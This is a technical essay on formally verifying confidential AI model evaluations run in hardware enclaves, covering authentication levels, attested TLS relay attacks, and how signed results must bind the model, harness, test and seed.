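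Such a protocol can't satisfy weak agreement, which requires the partner to have been running it, apparently with that client. It therefore fails both higher levels too, even if the two sides agree on all other data. For example, a regulator who reads the result evidence a month after a run gets only aliveness in Lowe's hierarchy, because the enclave ran for D and E. The evidence ties R to cM and cT, but the regulator would get the same level if the evidence contained no data.

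Wilson and colleagues fill the gap with two levels that leave out the client's identity:

```
one-way non-injective agreement:
    Ex e2 #j. EnclaveRuns(e2, s, R) @j
one-way injective agreement:
    Ex e2 #j. EnclaveRuns(e2, s, R) @j
      & not (Ex e3 #i2. EvalAccepts(e3, s, R) @i2 & not (#i2 = #i))
```

Together with the original four they form a grid:

| What else the claim guarantees | Partner has the right client | Partner may have another client |
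|---|---|---|
| Same data, and no replay | Injective agreement | One-way injective agreement |
| Same data | Non-injective agreement | One-way non-injective agreement |
| Nothing more | Weak agreement | Aliveness |

Each level implies the one below it and the one to its right. Weak agreement and one-way non-injective agreement don't imply each other, and neither do non-injective agreement and one-way injective agreement. To prove this, Wilson and colleagues built four small protocols, one for each of these levels. Each protocol satisfies its level in every run but has a run that violates the other level in the pair. They checked in Tamarin that each protocol satisfies its level.

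They then apply the grid to a medical device that must prove its software is intact. Aliveness prevents another device from answering in its place, one-way non-injective agreement prevents tampering with the measurement, and one-way injective agreement prevents replay. They see no benefit in having the device name the client, because the protocol ends once the device answers.

In a confidential evaluation, the enclave then receives secrets and returns a result, so the client's identity can matter. Suppose E doesn't sign the test items, and the enclave encrypts the mark for each item with a reply key that arrives with E's nonce. The host replaces E's reply key with F's. F reads the marks, re-encrypts them for E and forwards them. One-way injective agreement holds, because E and the enclave agree on s and R and there is no replay, but weak agreement fails because the enclave was serving F.

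Sardar goes further than Wilson and colleagues and drops the client's identity. The hierarchy Sardar presented in November 2025 has three levels: aliveness, one-way non-injective agreement and one-way injective agreement. Each also has a "recent" version, which limits how old the partner's run may be. Sardar objects that weak agreement is stronger than one-way agreement, because the server has to agree on the client's identity, and that no placement of the client's event and the server's event makes its formula true.

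The objection about placement is convincing for a server that never learns who its client is. But in the example protocol, the enclave can take E's key from its settings, so `EnclaveRuns` can include that key. The objection about strength is too broad. Wilson and colleagues prove that weak agreement isn't stronger than one-way non-injective agreement, because a server can identify the right client but have the wrong data.

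Sardar's version is simpler and suits attestation standards, where the client is often anonymous. Sardar (2026) proposes it to people who write such standards at the IETF in *Guidelines for Security Considerations of RATS*, a draft that is still mostly an outline. The full grid is more useful for a confidential evaluation, because D and E need the client's identity and an outside reader doesn't. The reader needs only the non-injective form, because many readers will accept the same published result and each acceptance after the first would violate the injective claim.

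It is also easy to choose too weak a level. *One For All* (2025) analyzes SANA, an attestation scheme whose designers wanted "unforgeability and freshness", and formalizes this as non-injective agreement on the device's response. That level allows a verifier to accept the same response twice, so any protection against replay must come from what the response contains. An early analysis of TLS 1.3 established one-way non-injective agreement, and Wilson and colleagues note that this doesn't show that replay is impossible.

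### Three parties

Lowe's levels relate two parties. In a confidential evaluation, D and E can each agree with an enclave without agreeing with each other.

Suppose a company offers evaluations as a service. Its program accepts any registered developer and any registered evaluator, and the evidence it gives each client covers only that client's input. D's evidence contains m, `pk(k)`, cM and nD, and E's contains m, `pk(k)`, cT and nE. D and E arrange to test D's model on T. The host is working with a rival developer and with evaluator F, and starts two enclaves:

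| Enclave | Model | Test | What happens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | D's | F's | D accepts the score as the result of E's test |
| 2 | The rival's | E's | E accepts the score as the result of D's model |

D agrees with enclave 1, and E with enclave 2, on everything in their respective evidence. Both agreements are injective, and both enclaves run the program correctly. But E publishes the rival's score under D's name, and D has let a stranger choose the prompts for its model.

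Guttman (2003), in *Authentication Tests and Disjoint Encryption*, treats *three-party agreement* as a separate goal, using a card payment between a customer, a merchant and a bank. If one of them completes a run, the other two must have begun runs with the same shared data, such as the parties' names and the total price. The shared data doesn't include secrets that only two of the parties share, such as the card number, which the merchant shouldn't see. In the example protocol, M and T are secrets of this kind, and the commitments let D and E agree on them without either seeing the other's secret.

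Returning to the original events without e, E's joint claim is:

```
lemma joint_for_E:
  "All s R #i. EvalAccepts(s, R) @i ==>
      (Ex #j #d. EnclaveRuns(s, R) @j & DevSends(s) @d
         & not (Ex #i2. EvalAccepts(s, R) @i2 & not (#i2 = #i)))
    | (Ex x #r. Leak('ak', x) @r & #r < #i)
    | (Ex x #r. Leak('kD', x) @r & #r < #i)"
```

E's joint claim extends its earlier claim about the result. It also requires that D sent a model in the same run and that E accepts the result only once, and it adds an exception for theft of D's signature key. D's joint claim has the same form, with `DevAccepts`, `EvalSends` and `'kE'` replacing their counterparts.

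The evaluation service violates this claim. E accepts a result from enclave 2, but D sent its model to enclave 1, which has a different `pk(k)`, so no `DevSends` matches. The attack fails in the example protocol because the enclave computes R only after receiving weights that D signed together with `pk(k)`, and D signs `pk(k)` only after checking start evidence that contains it. An enclave makes a new key for each run and issues its start evidence once, so D must have seen the same s as E.

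The joint claim uses `DevSends(s)` because D can't agree with E on R before D has received R. Basin shows the same limit in the Yahalom protocol, where a server gives two parties a shared key through one of them. The party that gets the key first can't have agreement on it with the other, who hasn't seen it yet. Here the host could deliver R to E and never to D, so it would be false to claim that D had accepted R whenever E did.

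If D is corrupt, the exception for kD always applies. E therefore also needs the two-party claim with the enclave, because that claim has no such exception.

Reusing two-party formulas can also cause a problem with injectivity. In Tamarin Prover's template, all parties record the same event, `Commit`, when they finish. If D and E both record it for the same s and R, the injective claim fails in every honest run, because two parties have accepted one run of the enclave. To avoid this with a shared event, the agreed data must include the roles of the two parties. The modeller can instead use separate events for D and E.

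Published analyses differ in how they treat the link between the two clients. *Confidential Serverless Computing* (2025) uses Tamarin to analyze enclaves that run a provider's function on a user's data. Its model assumes that the user gets the function's public key from the provider over a secure channel, so the proof does not cover that part of their agreement. The example protocol makes a similar assumption in step 1, when D and E agree on H.

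*LURK-T* (Shobiri, Pourali and colleagues, 2024) splits a web server into an engine that communicates with the browser and an enclave that holds the private key. A compromised engine might request signatures that belong to no real connection. The enclave therefore does more of the checking itself, working on the full exchange between browser and engine instead of a hash supplied by the engine. The example protocol applies the same idea by putting both signed commitments through one enclave.

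### Who gets the blame and who gets the credit

If E's joint claim holds, D has put forward the model behind cM, but this doesn't establish that D deserves the score. *Two Facets of Authentication* (Abadi, 1998) distinguishes *responsibility* from *credit*. A file server that receives a deletion request needs someone with the authority to take responsibility for it. To give credit for an answer, the organizer of a contest with a prize for factoring a large number needs to know whose answer it was.

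A protocol can be good enough for assigning responsibility but not for assigning credit. In one of Abadi's examples, A makes a short-term key pair, signs the public key with a long-term key, and signs later messages with the short-term key. An attacker, C, can intercept the short-term public key and sign it as C's own. If A then sends a winning contest entry, C can forward it and get the prize. The attack is much less serious for the file server, because C only makes itself responsible for A's requests.

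A rival can steal credit for a model in the same way. Suppose D signs only cM in the evaluation service, and sends M encrypted but unsigned. Since cM is public, the rival can sign it too, and the host can give the enclave the rival's signature instead of D's. D finds the right cM and nD in the start evidence, so it sends M. The enclave then computes a genuine score for D's model but lists the rival as its developer.

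The example protocol prevents this because its settings fix D's key. Step 4 would also help on its own, because the developer must sign M and rM, and a rival who has copied only cM has neither. Abadi's remedy is to put the source's name inside the message. A commitment of the form `h(<D, M, rM>)`, where D is the developer's name, would do this, provided the enclave checks the name.

Abadi also warns that a proof about honest participants may establish responsibility but not credit, because honest participants never try to claim other people's messages. A formal model with a single honest developer would miss the rival's attack, so the attacker in the model needs a registered developer's key of their own.

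So a signed result from the example protocol, together with D's signed commitment, is good proof that D is responsible for the tested model. Anyone can check that D put the model forward, and D can't disown it later except by claiming that someone stole kD. In Guttman's payment protocol, a party has to reveal the contents of the transaction to prove responsibility to an outsider. Here, because of the commitment, a regulator can hold D responsible without seeing M.

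The result proves less about who deserves credit for the model. It shows that someone with D's key had the weights, but D could have downloaded an open-weight model, changed it slightly and submitted it. A signature on the weights can't show who trained them. This matters on a leaderboard that credits developers, but hardly matters to a regulator who wants to know which company answers for a dangerous model.

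### The agreement each party needs

D and E take their greatest risk when they send M and T, before there is any result, so each needs agreement with the enclave at that point too. To support this, the enclave can record `EnclaveStarts(s)` just before it sends the start evidence. D can't yet have agreement with E, because anyone can send the enclave a nonce, and E may not have joined the run.

| Who needs it | When | Agreement with | On which data | Level | Who must be honest |
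|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| D | Before sending M | The enclave | m, `pk(k)`, cM, cT, nD | Injective | The enclave |
| D | On accepting R | The enclave | s and R | Injective | The enclave |
| D | On accepting R | E | s | Injective | The enclave and E |
| E | Before sending T | The enclave | m, `pk(k)`, cM, cT, nE | Injective | The enclave |
| E | On accepting R | The enclave | s and R | Injective | The enclave |
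| E | On accepting R | D | s | Injective | The enclave and D |
| An outside reader | On reading R | The enclave | m, cM, cT, R | One-way non-injective | The enclave |

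## Tying the attestation to the machine and the connection

Before sending M, D has agreement with some enclave that runs H, but the measurement m identifies only the software. If a thousand machines are running H, D can't tell from m which of them will receive the weights, who owns that machine, or who can open its case. If D sends the weights over an ordinary network connection, D also needs to know that the connection ends inside the enclave that produced the evidence.

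### A program, a chip or an owner

Sakurai (2026) points out in *TEE Anchor* that ordinary attestation proves what code is running but not where. The major enclave technologies give each processor a unique identifier, which is in the evidence on AMD's chips and in the manufacturer's certificate that comes with the evidence on Intel's. The identifier distinguishes one chip from another but doesn't reveal the owner. In Sakurai's scheme, an organisation signs a certificate for the identifier of each chip it manages, and D compares the certified identifier with the one supplied with the evidence. This check takes about five milliseconds.

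Sakurai also describes three alternatives. Intel has a similar scheme for its own chips. AMD offers cloud companies a signing key that identifies the company instead of the chip. The Proof of Cloud Alliance, a group of independent organisations, keeps a shared register of chips and their physical locations. Its members may inspect a machine on site before registering it.

All this matters mainly because not every certified chip is sound. In *DDRop*, De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues (2026) built a small, cheap device that sits on a server's memory bus and drops chosen writes. They used it to forge evidence on Intel TDX, Intel's technology for protecting whole virtual machines. *Mior* (2026) describes an attack on AMD's equivalent, SEV-SNP, that needs no physical device. A malicious host can use it to read and change protected memory or to forge evidence.

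So far, E's claims hold unless someone steals the attestation key of any certified chip. If E accepts only chips on a list, this exception can be limited to keys stolen from those chips. A key from an unlisted machine in the attacker's possession is then useless, because the manufacturer's certificate ties the key to that machine's identifier.

An operator's certificate only helps against outsiders, though. If D is also the host, the certificate shows that the party E is worried about controls the machine. E would do better with a machine in somebody else's data centre.

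### Diversion and relay

In the example protocol, D encrypts M directly with the public key in the evidence. Many real systems instead open a TLS connection to the enclave and send everything through it. Combining attestation with TLS is called *attested TLS*, and it can fail in two ways.

In a *diversion*, the client's connection reaches a machine other than the intended one. That machine may be a genuine enclave running the agreed program, so its evidence can be valid.

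In a *relay*, the client accepts genuine evidence from one machine for a connection that ends at another. Suppose the evidence contains only the measurement and E's nonce, and E doesn't check the server's identity in any other way. The attacker opens one connection with E, whose key is q1, and another with the enclave, whose key is q2:

```
E to attacker          nE                    encrypted with q1
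attacker to enclave    nE                    encrypted with q2
enclave to attacker    sign(<m, nE>, ak)     encrypted with q2
attacker to E          sign(<m, nE>, ak)     encrypted with q1
E to attacker          T                     encrypted with q1
attacker to enclave    T                     encrypted with q2
```

The nonce doesn't help E, because a live enclave answers it. The attacker reads T while relaying it to the enclave, which then runs the test as usual. E gets a correct score with valid evidence, so it has no reason to suspect anything. *Session Attestation for Unmodified TLS Services in Confidential Virtual Machines* includes in its definition of the attack that the genuine service keeps working, so the client still gets the expected answer.

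### The claim that excludes relay

To exclude relay, the claim has to mention the connection's key. Let `ClientConn(ev, q)` record that D or E has accepted evidence ev on a connection with key q, and let `EnclaveConn(ev, q)` record that the enclave has issued ev for a connection with key q. The *correlation property* that Sardar uses is then:

```
All ev q1 q2 #i #j.
  ClientConn(ev, q1) @i & EnclaveConn(ev, q2) @j ==> q1 = q2
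```

If the client and the enclave have the same evidence, they must also have the same key. The relay above violates this, because E and the enclave share the evidence but have different keys, q1 and q2.

If an attacker forges the evidence, correlation holds trivially, because no enclave records that evidence and the left side of the formula is never true. D and E therefore also need agreement on the evidence, meaning that some enclave recorded ev. Together, the two claims guarantee that whenever a client accepts ev on a connection with key q, an enclave has issued ev for a connection with key q. Correlation also requires new evidence for every connection, because an enclave that sends the same evidence to two honest clients violates it even without an attack.

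"The connection's key" is still ambiguous, because TLS 1.3 computes several keys in turn. The client picks a secret x and sends g^x, and the server picks a secret y and sends g^y. These public values are called key shares. Both sides can now compute g^xy, but an eavesdropper can't. The server then sends its certificate, signs the messages so far with the matching private key, and sends a Finished message that authenticates the exchange. At each stage, both sides derive keys from g^xy and a hash of the messages up to that point.

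Sardar, Dubeyko and Jacquet (2026), in *Intra-handshake.fail (CVE-2026-33697)*, accordingly distinguish three levels of binding:

| Level | Evidence fixes | Computed from | What the key encrypts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The shared secret g^xy | The two key shares | Nothing directly |
| 2 | The client's handshake key | g^xy and both sides' opening messages | The client's own Finished message |
| 3 | The client's application key | g^xy and everything up to the server's Finished message | The client's data, such as M or T |

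Each level implies the ones before it. If two parties have the same application key, they must have derived it from the same g^xy and the same messages, so they also have the same handshake key.

D and E care about level 3 because M and T travel under the application key. But evidence sent during the handshake can't contain that key or a hash of it. The key depends on all the server's messages up to Finished, including the one that carries the evidence, so the enclave can't compute the key until the evidence exists. Sardar and colleagues conclude that attestation during the handshake can reach level 2 at most.

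### Two protocols that replaced the certificate

*Identity Crisis in Confidential Computing* (Sardar, Moustafa and Aura, 2026), the first of two ProVerif studies of attested TLS, analyzes a version of Intel's RA-TLS and a draft IETF standard, TLS-a. In RA-TLS, the enclave makes a key pair for signing handshakes and puts a hash of the public key into its evidence before any client connects. It then presents this evidence instead of a normal certificate. TLS-a is similar, but the enclave makes the evidence during the handshake and includes a nonce from the client.

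Sardar lists the goals and results. The second column gives the stolen keys that excuse a failure, leaving out the exceptions for weak cryptography:

| Goal | Excused if the attacker has | RA-TLS | TLS-a |
|---|---|---|---|
| Integrity of the evidence | Attestation key | Holds | Holds |
| Freshness of the evidence | Attestation key | Fails | Holds |
| Secrecy of the attestation key | Attestation key | Holds | Holds |
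| Secrecy of the enclave's signing key | Attestation or signing key | Holds | Holds |
| Secrecy of the client's application key | Attestation or signing key | Holds | Holds |
| Server authentication (two versions) | Attestation or signing key | Fails | Fails |
| Binding at levels 1, 2 and 3 | Nothing | Fails | Fails |
| Agreement on all parameters | Attestation or signing key | Fails | Fails |

Server authentication fails because neither protocol checks who the server is. If evidence replaces a certificate, the client learns what software the server runs but not whose server it is. An attacker who controls the network can then send the connection to any machine that runs the same software in an enclave. Sardar told the IETF's TLS group in February 2025 that this attack works even if attestation is perfect.

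The diversion is more damaging if the attacker has stolen the attestation key of any machine in the world, because that machine can then run the attacker's program and still pass the client's checks. The manufacturer could revoke the key, but a hostile cloud company has no incentive to report the theft.

The binding goals have no exceptions, so a single attack that uses a stolen key is enough to refute them. The same table shows that an attacker never learns the client's application key without a stolen key or weak cryptography to exploit. The binding failures therefore don't mean that anyone on the network can read what clients send over RA-TLS or TLS-a.

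Sardar recommends using a normal certificate as well as evidence, so that the attacker has to break the intended machine and not just any machine. All five repairs that Sardar later analyzed restored server authentication and agreement on all parameters. Only one, which also put a value derived from the handshake's secret into the evidence, achieved binding at levels 1 and 2, and none achieved level 3.

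A certificate needs a lasting identity, and it isn't clear what that is for an enclave. The enclave in the example protocol exists for one run and has a program, a chip and a fresh key, but no name. Sardar asks who would issue the certificate, why anyone should trust the issuer, and how the certified private key would get into the enclave.

### Seven ways to bind the evidence

The second study, by Sardar, Dubeyko and Jacquet, starts from a protocol that already has a repair for diversion, so that any remaining attack is a relay. They tried seven values that an enclave could put into evidence during the handshake:

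- the client's ordinary TLS nonce
- a separate nonce for attestation
- the early exporter, a value computed from the client's first message
- the server's public signing key
- the attestation nonce with the early exporter
- the attestation nonce with the public key
- all of the last three ingredients together

ProVerif found a relay attack on all seven, because none contains a secret that only the two ends of the connection share. An attacker in the middle sees the client's first message and can repeat it to the enclave, so the nonces and the early exporter don't prevent the attack.

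Including the public key in the evidence makes the attack harder, because the attacker has to steal the matching private key. With that key, the attacker picks a new y, completes a handshake with the client, and signs it as the enclave would. The real enclave supplies the evidence, including the answer to the client's nonce. Because the evidence contains the right public key, the client accepts it and sends its data encrypted with a key the attacker knows.

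Several products used these bindings. Cocos AI, a platform for joint computation in enclaves, and Contrast, from Edgeless Systems, combined the attestation nonce with the public key. Meta's AI system used only the TLS nonce. Miladinovic, Djukic and Oina write in *TLS and TEEs*, Cocos AI's reply to the study, that the security firm Trail of Bits had audited Meta's system without using formal methods and had not found the attack.

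The public catalogue of software vulnerabilities lists the flaw in Cocos AI as CVE-2026-33697, with a severity of 7.5 out of 10. It affects versions 0.4.0 to 0.8.2. According to OffSeq's *CVE-2026-33697*, an attacker first has to extract the enclave's private key, through physical access or an advanced attack on the processor.

Sardar, Dubeyko and colleagues (2026), in *Intra-handshake (aka Early) Attestation Considered Harmful*, give a timeline of what followed. They told the first vendor in October 2025, and the CVE appeared in March 2026. In July, the Confidential Computing Consortium, an industry group, archived its sample implementation, and the designers of TLS-a withdrew their draft. Privasys, another vendor, published a series of advisories in September and moved to attestation after the handshake.

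Cocos AI accepted the finding and redesigned its protocol. Oina and Miladinovic report in *Beyond the Identity Crisis* that the new version reaches level 2. Contrast's status is less clear. Sardar and colleagues still describe both Contrast and Meta's system as vulnerable in their September draft, but OffSeq reports in *Contrast before 1.16.0 is susceptible to remote attestation relay attacks* (2026) that the flaw affects only versions before 1.16.0.

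### How much a stolen key changes

Defenders of attestation during the handshake dispute how much the ProVerif results matter, but not the results themselves. Miladinovic and colleagues argue that their old protocol was secure as long as the private key never left the enclave. Cocos AI makes a new key for every connection, so an attacker would have to break the enclave's isolation and intercept network traffic at the right moment. They still decided to change the protocol, because a design shouldn't depend entirely on one assumption.

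Sakurai goes further by assuming that only a physical attack can leak the server's key. If the evidence includes that key, a relay needs such a leak, so proof that the machine is in a guarded data centre would prevent relay as well as diversion. The argument is valid, but the assumption is doubtful. Sakurai excludes bugs in the program by definition and treats unknown processor flaws as impossible to defend against. *Mior* is a software attack, and a program can also make a key so predictable that an attacker can guess it. Sardar and colleagues point to AMD processors whose random number instruction could return poor random values while reporting success. An enclave might use such values to make its signing key, and the evidence would look the same.

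A stronger argument for the defence is that an attacker who can read a private key in an enclave's memory can probably read M and T there too, and wouldn't need a relay. But the attacker may get the key before D has sent anything, for example from a weak random number generator or from an operator who installs the key from outside. If the key is long-lived, one theft also lets the attacker impersonate the enclave in every later run.

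Sardar and colleagues also point out that the CVE's severity score of 7.5 is higher than the scores of several hardware attacks on enclaves, which range from 2.5 to 5.9. They conclude that attested TLS is currently one of the weakest links in confidential computing. The comparison is a little misleading because the two weaknesses can be steps of a single attack, since the attacker may use a hardware attack to get the key for the relay.

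### Binding to the key share

A more modest fix makes the stolen signing key useless for a relay. *Session Attestation for Unmodified TLS Services in Confidential Virtual Machines* proposes TLSLatch, which puts a hash of the server's key share, Y = g^y, into the evidence. The client checks the hash against the Y it received in its own handshake. A small program on the client's machine lets the first TLS message through and then holds back everything else until this check succeeds.

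Suppose the attacker has stolen the signing key. If the attacker chooses a new y, the hash in the evidence doesn't match, and the signing key can't fix the mismatch. If the attacker passes on the enclave's real Y, the evidence matches, but the attacker still can't compute g^xy without knowing x or y.

The paper proves on this basis that the signing key alone isn't enough to read the client's data. The proof is by hand and makes four assumptions:

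- Nobody can forge the evidence or find two key shares with the same hash.
- The enclave attests only to key shares that its own TLS software made, and keeps y and the resulting keys secret.
- The client sends nothing secret until both the evidence and the TLS handshake have passed their checks.
- TLS itself is secure.

Much depends on the second assumption because TLSLatch monitors network traffic from inside the protected machine. D and E therefore have to trust the operating system and TLS software there to handle y properly, and they would have to include both in the measurement.

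Secrecy requires less than correlation, which is why this result seems to conflict with the claim that only level 3 is good enough. Suppose the attacker forwards the enclave's Y to D but gives the enclave a different client share in place of D's. D and the enclave have the same evidence but different shared secrets. If D records `ClientConn` as soon as the evidence passes its check, even level 1 fails. But the attacker can't compute D's secret, so the rest of D's handshake fails and D never sends M.

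The same paper describes TLS+RA, an earlier proposal that, like TLSLatch, uses the current handshake. TLS+RA binds evidence to the shared secret but needs changes to the TLS software. In both designs, the attacker has to steal a secret that belongs to a single connection. Apple's Private Cloud Compute and Alibaba's confidential AI service instead attest to keys that they replace from time to time, so a stolen key remains useful until the next replacement.

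### Attesting after the handshake

Evidence that the enclave produces after the handshake can depend on all of it. TLS lets both ends compute an *exported value* from the secrets of a finished handshake. The enclave computes this value, x1, and sends `sign(<m, n, x1>, ak)`, where n is the client's nonce. The client computes the value for its own connection and compares it with x1. A relay involves two connections with different exported values, so the comparison fails.

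The enclave has to compute x1 from its own connection. If the host could ask it to sign any value, an attacker could supply the value from the client's connection and the relay would work again. Attestation after the handshake also leaves the connection open briefly before the client knows what is at the other end, so the client has to hold back M or T until it knows.

Sardar recommends this approach and knew of no attacks on it in April 2026, when work on a formal proof was still under way. The approach also suits the many services that need to check an enclave repeatedly during a long connection. They need attestation after the handshake anyway, and also doing it during the handshake complicates the protocol. An evaluation that lasts minutes may not need repeated checks, but it can use the same method once, at the start.

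The IETF formed a working group called SEAT (Secure Evidence and Attestation Transport) to standardize such protocols. Sardar (2026), who argued for creating the group, describes it as the first in the IETF's history with formal analysis in its charter. In September 2026, the competing proposals were still drafts. One attests after the handshake, while another attests during the handshake and adds a later step for repeated checks. Sardar and colleagues object that the value this second proposal uses in the handshake contains no shared secret, so a relay remains possible until the later step.

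Sardar has a stake in the first draft, calling it "our post-handshake proposal" in *Identity Crisis in Confidential Computing*. Steve Van Lare of Anjuna, which sells enclave software, has a commercial interest in a third approach. In *The Attested TLS Flaw Is Real*, Van Lare (2026) proposes to attest each enclave first, give it a secret only if it passes, and derive the connection from that secret. This can prevent relay if the secret is encrypted with a key in the evidence, as in the example protocol. To prevent diversion, the client still has to check which chip it is connected to, because any genuine chip running identical software can attest. Van Lare says the approach already prevents diversion because an impostor running identical software couldn't attest.

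### Before D and E send their secrets

Suppose D and E each use a TLS connection and accept only chips on a list. Let `DevReady(ev, q, c)` record that D has accepted evidence ev from chip c on a connection with application key q and is about to send M. The enclave's event now includes c as well, and `Leak('ak', c)` means that the attacker has stolen that chip's attestation key. D's claim is:

```
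lemma connection_for_D:
  "All ev q c #i. DevReady(ev, q, c) @i ==>
      (Ex #j. EnclaveConn(ev, q, c) @j & #j < #i)
    | (Ex #r. Leak('ak', c) @r & #r < #i)"
```

The shared key q rules out relay, and c rules out diversion to a machine that isn't on the list. E's claim is the same, except that it uses the event `EvalReady`. Each party also needs a separate claim that the attacker never learns q, since agreeing on a key doesn't make it secret.

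Without TLS, the public key `pk(k)` can replace q. In the example protocol, an attacker who relays the evidence receives only a ciphertext, which no one but the enclave can decrypt. The protocol doesn't prevent diversion, because D and E don't check the chip's identifier. To prevent it, they would have to add that check to step 4.

With two separate connections, D and E could also reach two different genuine enclaves, as they did with the evaluation service. The evidence on both connections should therefore contain the same `pk(k)` and the same two commitments, even if neither party uses `pk(k)` to encrypt anything.

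D and E may reasonably use different lists of chips. D can accept machines in its own data centre, since D isn't worried about its own staff reading M. E needs a list from someone D doesn't control. The run can only use a chip that both accept.

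## Tying the result to the model, the harness and the test

Once D and E have checked the machine and the connection, they can send M and T. The machine returns a short signed statement containing R. *Result integrity* means that R is the score of the committed model on the committed test.

E's agreement with the enclave doesn't guarantee this, because agreement requires only that both recorded the same s and R. If the enclave's program skips checking the openings in step 5, D can commit to a cautious model and send a reckless one. E and the enclave still agree on cM, cT and R, but R is the score of a model that doesn't match cM.

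The claim therefore has to mention M and T themselves. Let `EnclaveComputes(m, M, rM, T, rT, R)` record that an enclave with measurement m ran the agreed harness on M and T and got R, where rM and rT are the random numbers that came with them. E's claim is:

```
lemma result_for_E:
  "All m y cM cT nD nE R #i.
     EvalAccepts(<m, y, cM, cT, nD, nE>, R) @i ==>
      (Ex M rM T rT #j.
           EnclaveComputes(m, M, rM, T, rT, R) @j & #j < #i
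         & cM = h(<M, rM>) & cT = h(<T, rT>)
         & R = eval(M, 'H', T))
    | (Ex x #r. Leak('ak', x) @r & #r < #i)"
```

Only one model and one test can open the two commitments. Because `eval` has no equations, the verifier does not examine how scoring works. If H has a bug that marks empty answers as correct, the claim still holds and E gets a wrong score with valid evidence.

D's version replaces `EvalAccepts` with `DevAccepts`. D also needs a claim about outsiders, because a false score hurts D when other people believe it. Let `ReaderAccepts(m, cM, cT, R)` record that an outsider has accepted a published result. The right side of the claim stays the same. The claim must hold even if E is corrupt and D took no part in the supposed run. Otherwise, E could invent a bad score for D's model.

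### What the signed statement has to contain

The result evidence in the example protocol is `sign(<result, m, cM, cT, nD, nE, R>, ak)`. The nonces are there for freshness. Each of the other values prevents a particular fraud on an outsider who sees only this statement:

| Missing value | What a dishonest party can do |
|---|---|
| R | Send the genuine signature with a score of 94 instead of 61 |
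| cM | Have a safer model tested and publish its score as the product's |
| cT | Publish the score from an easy warm-up test as the score on the hard one |
| m | Load a program into a genuine enclave that signs a score of 100 for any two commitments |
| `result` | Pass off start evidence as a result |

On real hardware, the chip adds m to all evidence, so nobody can leave it out. The equivalent mistake is to check the signature but forget to compare the measurement with the expected value.

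E doesn't need cM and cT in the result, because E can use the nonces to match the result to the start evidence, which contains both. An outsider can't rely on this match, even if D and E publish the start evidence, because D and E could collude and give the same two nonces to two enclaves. The first enclave's start evidence would contain the product's commitment, while the second enclave would test a safer model. The outsider would see matching nonces and attribute the second enclave's score to the product. Including cM in the result prevents this.

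The label `result` prevents the host from passing off the start evidence as the result. Suppose the enclave used no labels and signed `<m, cM, cT, nD, nE, pk(k)>` at the start and `<m, cM, cT, nD, nE, R>` at the end. After E has sent T, the host sends E the start evidence again. The signature, measurement, commitments and nonce are all correct, so E takes `pk(k)` for the result. A verifier would report this as an attack on result integrity, because no enclave ever computed `pk(k)` as a score. In practice, E's software would probably notice if it expected a percentage, but if R is the hash of a longer report, it looks as random as a public key. The example protocol happens to order its values differently in the two statements, which also stops this attack, but that is not a safeguard to rely on.

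Labels matter more on real hardware because software can add so little data to the evidence. Intel TDX allows only 64 bytes, according to CENSUS's *Challenging the Boundaries of Confidential Computing for AI* (2025). An enclave with six values to report would hash them and put the hash into the evidence. E gets the values from the host and recomputes the hash. The label has to be one of the hashed values, since nobody can tell from a hash what kind of statement it came from.

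An enclave can also sign results with its own key. *CACTEE* (Akkus and Rimac, 2026) describes a system that issues certificates about private datasets, models and software. A small enclave, the controller, makes a key pair when it starts, and its evidence contains the measurement m and a hash of the public key. At the end of a computation, the controller signs the hashes of the code, the inputs and the outputs, with an optional nonce. Anyone can check the certificate after the enclave has shut down. The signed result doesn't include m, but the evidence links the signing key to it. The paper's list of signed values has no label for the kind of statement, which is harmless as long as the key signs only certificates.

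### What counts as the model

A signed cM covers only the data included in M. If M is just the weights file, D can change the tested system a great deal without changing cM. *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) lists ways a provider could secretly save money on a model it sells, including coarser number formats, skipped layers, a shortened context and a cheaper system prompt. A developer could change the same parts of the system to raise its test score instead.

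For each setting, D and E have to decide whether it belongs to M, to H or in a field of its own. I'd go by who needs it secret and who should be able to change it:

| Setting | Where | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Weights and adapters | M | D wants both secret, and both determine the answers |
| D's own system prompt | M | It may be secret, so it can't be in H, which E reads |
| Number format of the stored weights | M | The same weights in fewer bits are a different model |
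| Sampling settings and length limits | H | They aren't secret, and E wants them equal for all developers |
| Random seed | Separate field | It changes with every run, and neither party should choose it |

An adapter is a small set of extra weights that modifies a large model. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) describes fine-tuning that changes the adapter while the base model stays fixed. A commitment to the base model is therefore the same with any adapter or none. D could pass the test with an adapter that makes the model refuse dangerous requests, then release the model without it. To prevent this, M should contain a list of adapters, even if the list is empty, and H should load only the adapters on the list.

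The system prompt that D ships with its product goes into M, because a few sentences of instructions can make a model refuse far more often. A system prompt that E writes to bring out a dangerous ability is part of the test, so it goes into T.

If the model is quantized, what counts as M depends on who converts it. If D sends weights already in 4-bit form, M is the 4-bit file. If the enclave makes the smaller copy itself, as the design by Schnabl and colleagues allows, M is the original and the conversion program belongs to H. A reader then has to check H to learn that the score is for the converted copy. Formats that the inference software sets at run time, such as the precision of its intermediate results, also belong to H.

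Song puts the sampling rule in the same commitment as the weights, number formats and hidden prompts. This suits a customer who buys a finished service whose provider keeps its settings private. E should use the same arrangement when testing a product with its normal settings. If E is comparing models from several developers, the settings should be in H.

Putting everything into one commitment has a drawback. If D changes one word of the system prompt, cM changes completely, and nobody can see that two results concern the same weights. D can avoid this by committing to the parts separately and hashing the commitments together:

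cM = h(<cW, cA, cP>)

Here cW commits to the weights, cA to the list of adapters and cP to the prompt, each with its own random number. If D reuses the random number for the weights, D can later reveal cW for both results to show that only the prompt or the adapters changed.

### The seed, and why a rerun may differ

A language model usually picks each token at random from a list of likely ones, so R also depends on a seed r, and the function becomes R = eval(M, H, T, r). If D chose the seed, D could try thousands on practice questions and submit the luckiest. Solberg (2026), in *Sable*, requires a seed that the server did not choose and derives it from a value sent by the client. In the example protocol, the enclave could use

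r = h(<seed, nD, nE, pk(k)>)

where `seed` is another public label. Neither D nor E controls `pk(k)`. The host can restart the enclave until it likes the resulting seed, but choosing a seed that improves the score takes both M and T, or at least a good guess at the missing one. The result evidence should contain r so that someone who later gets M and T can repeat the run.

Even with the same seed, a rerun may give a different score. Models normally calculate with rounded decimal numbers, and the rounding depends on the order of the additions. Solberg points out that the results change with the GPU program and with the number of requests the machine handles at once, and that one changed token changes every token after it. So `eval` is not quite a function of its inputs, although the symbolic model treats it as one. The enclave can attest only that it ran H once on these inputs and got R. A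 rerun that scores 70.8 percent instead of 71 isn't evidence of fraud.

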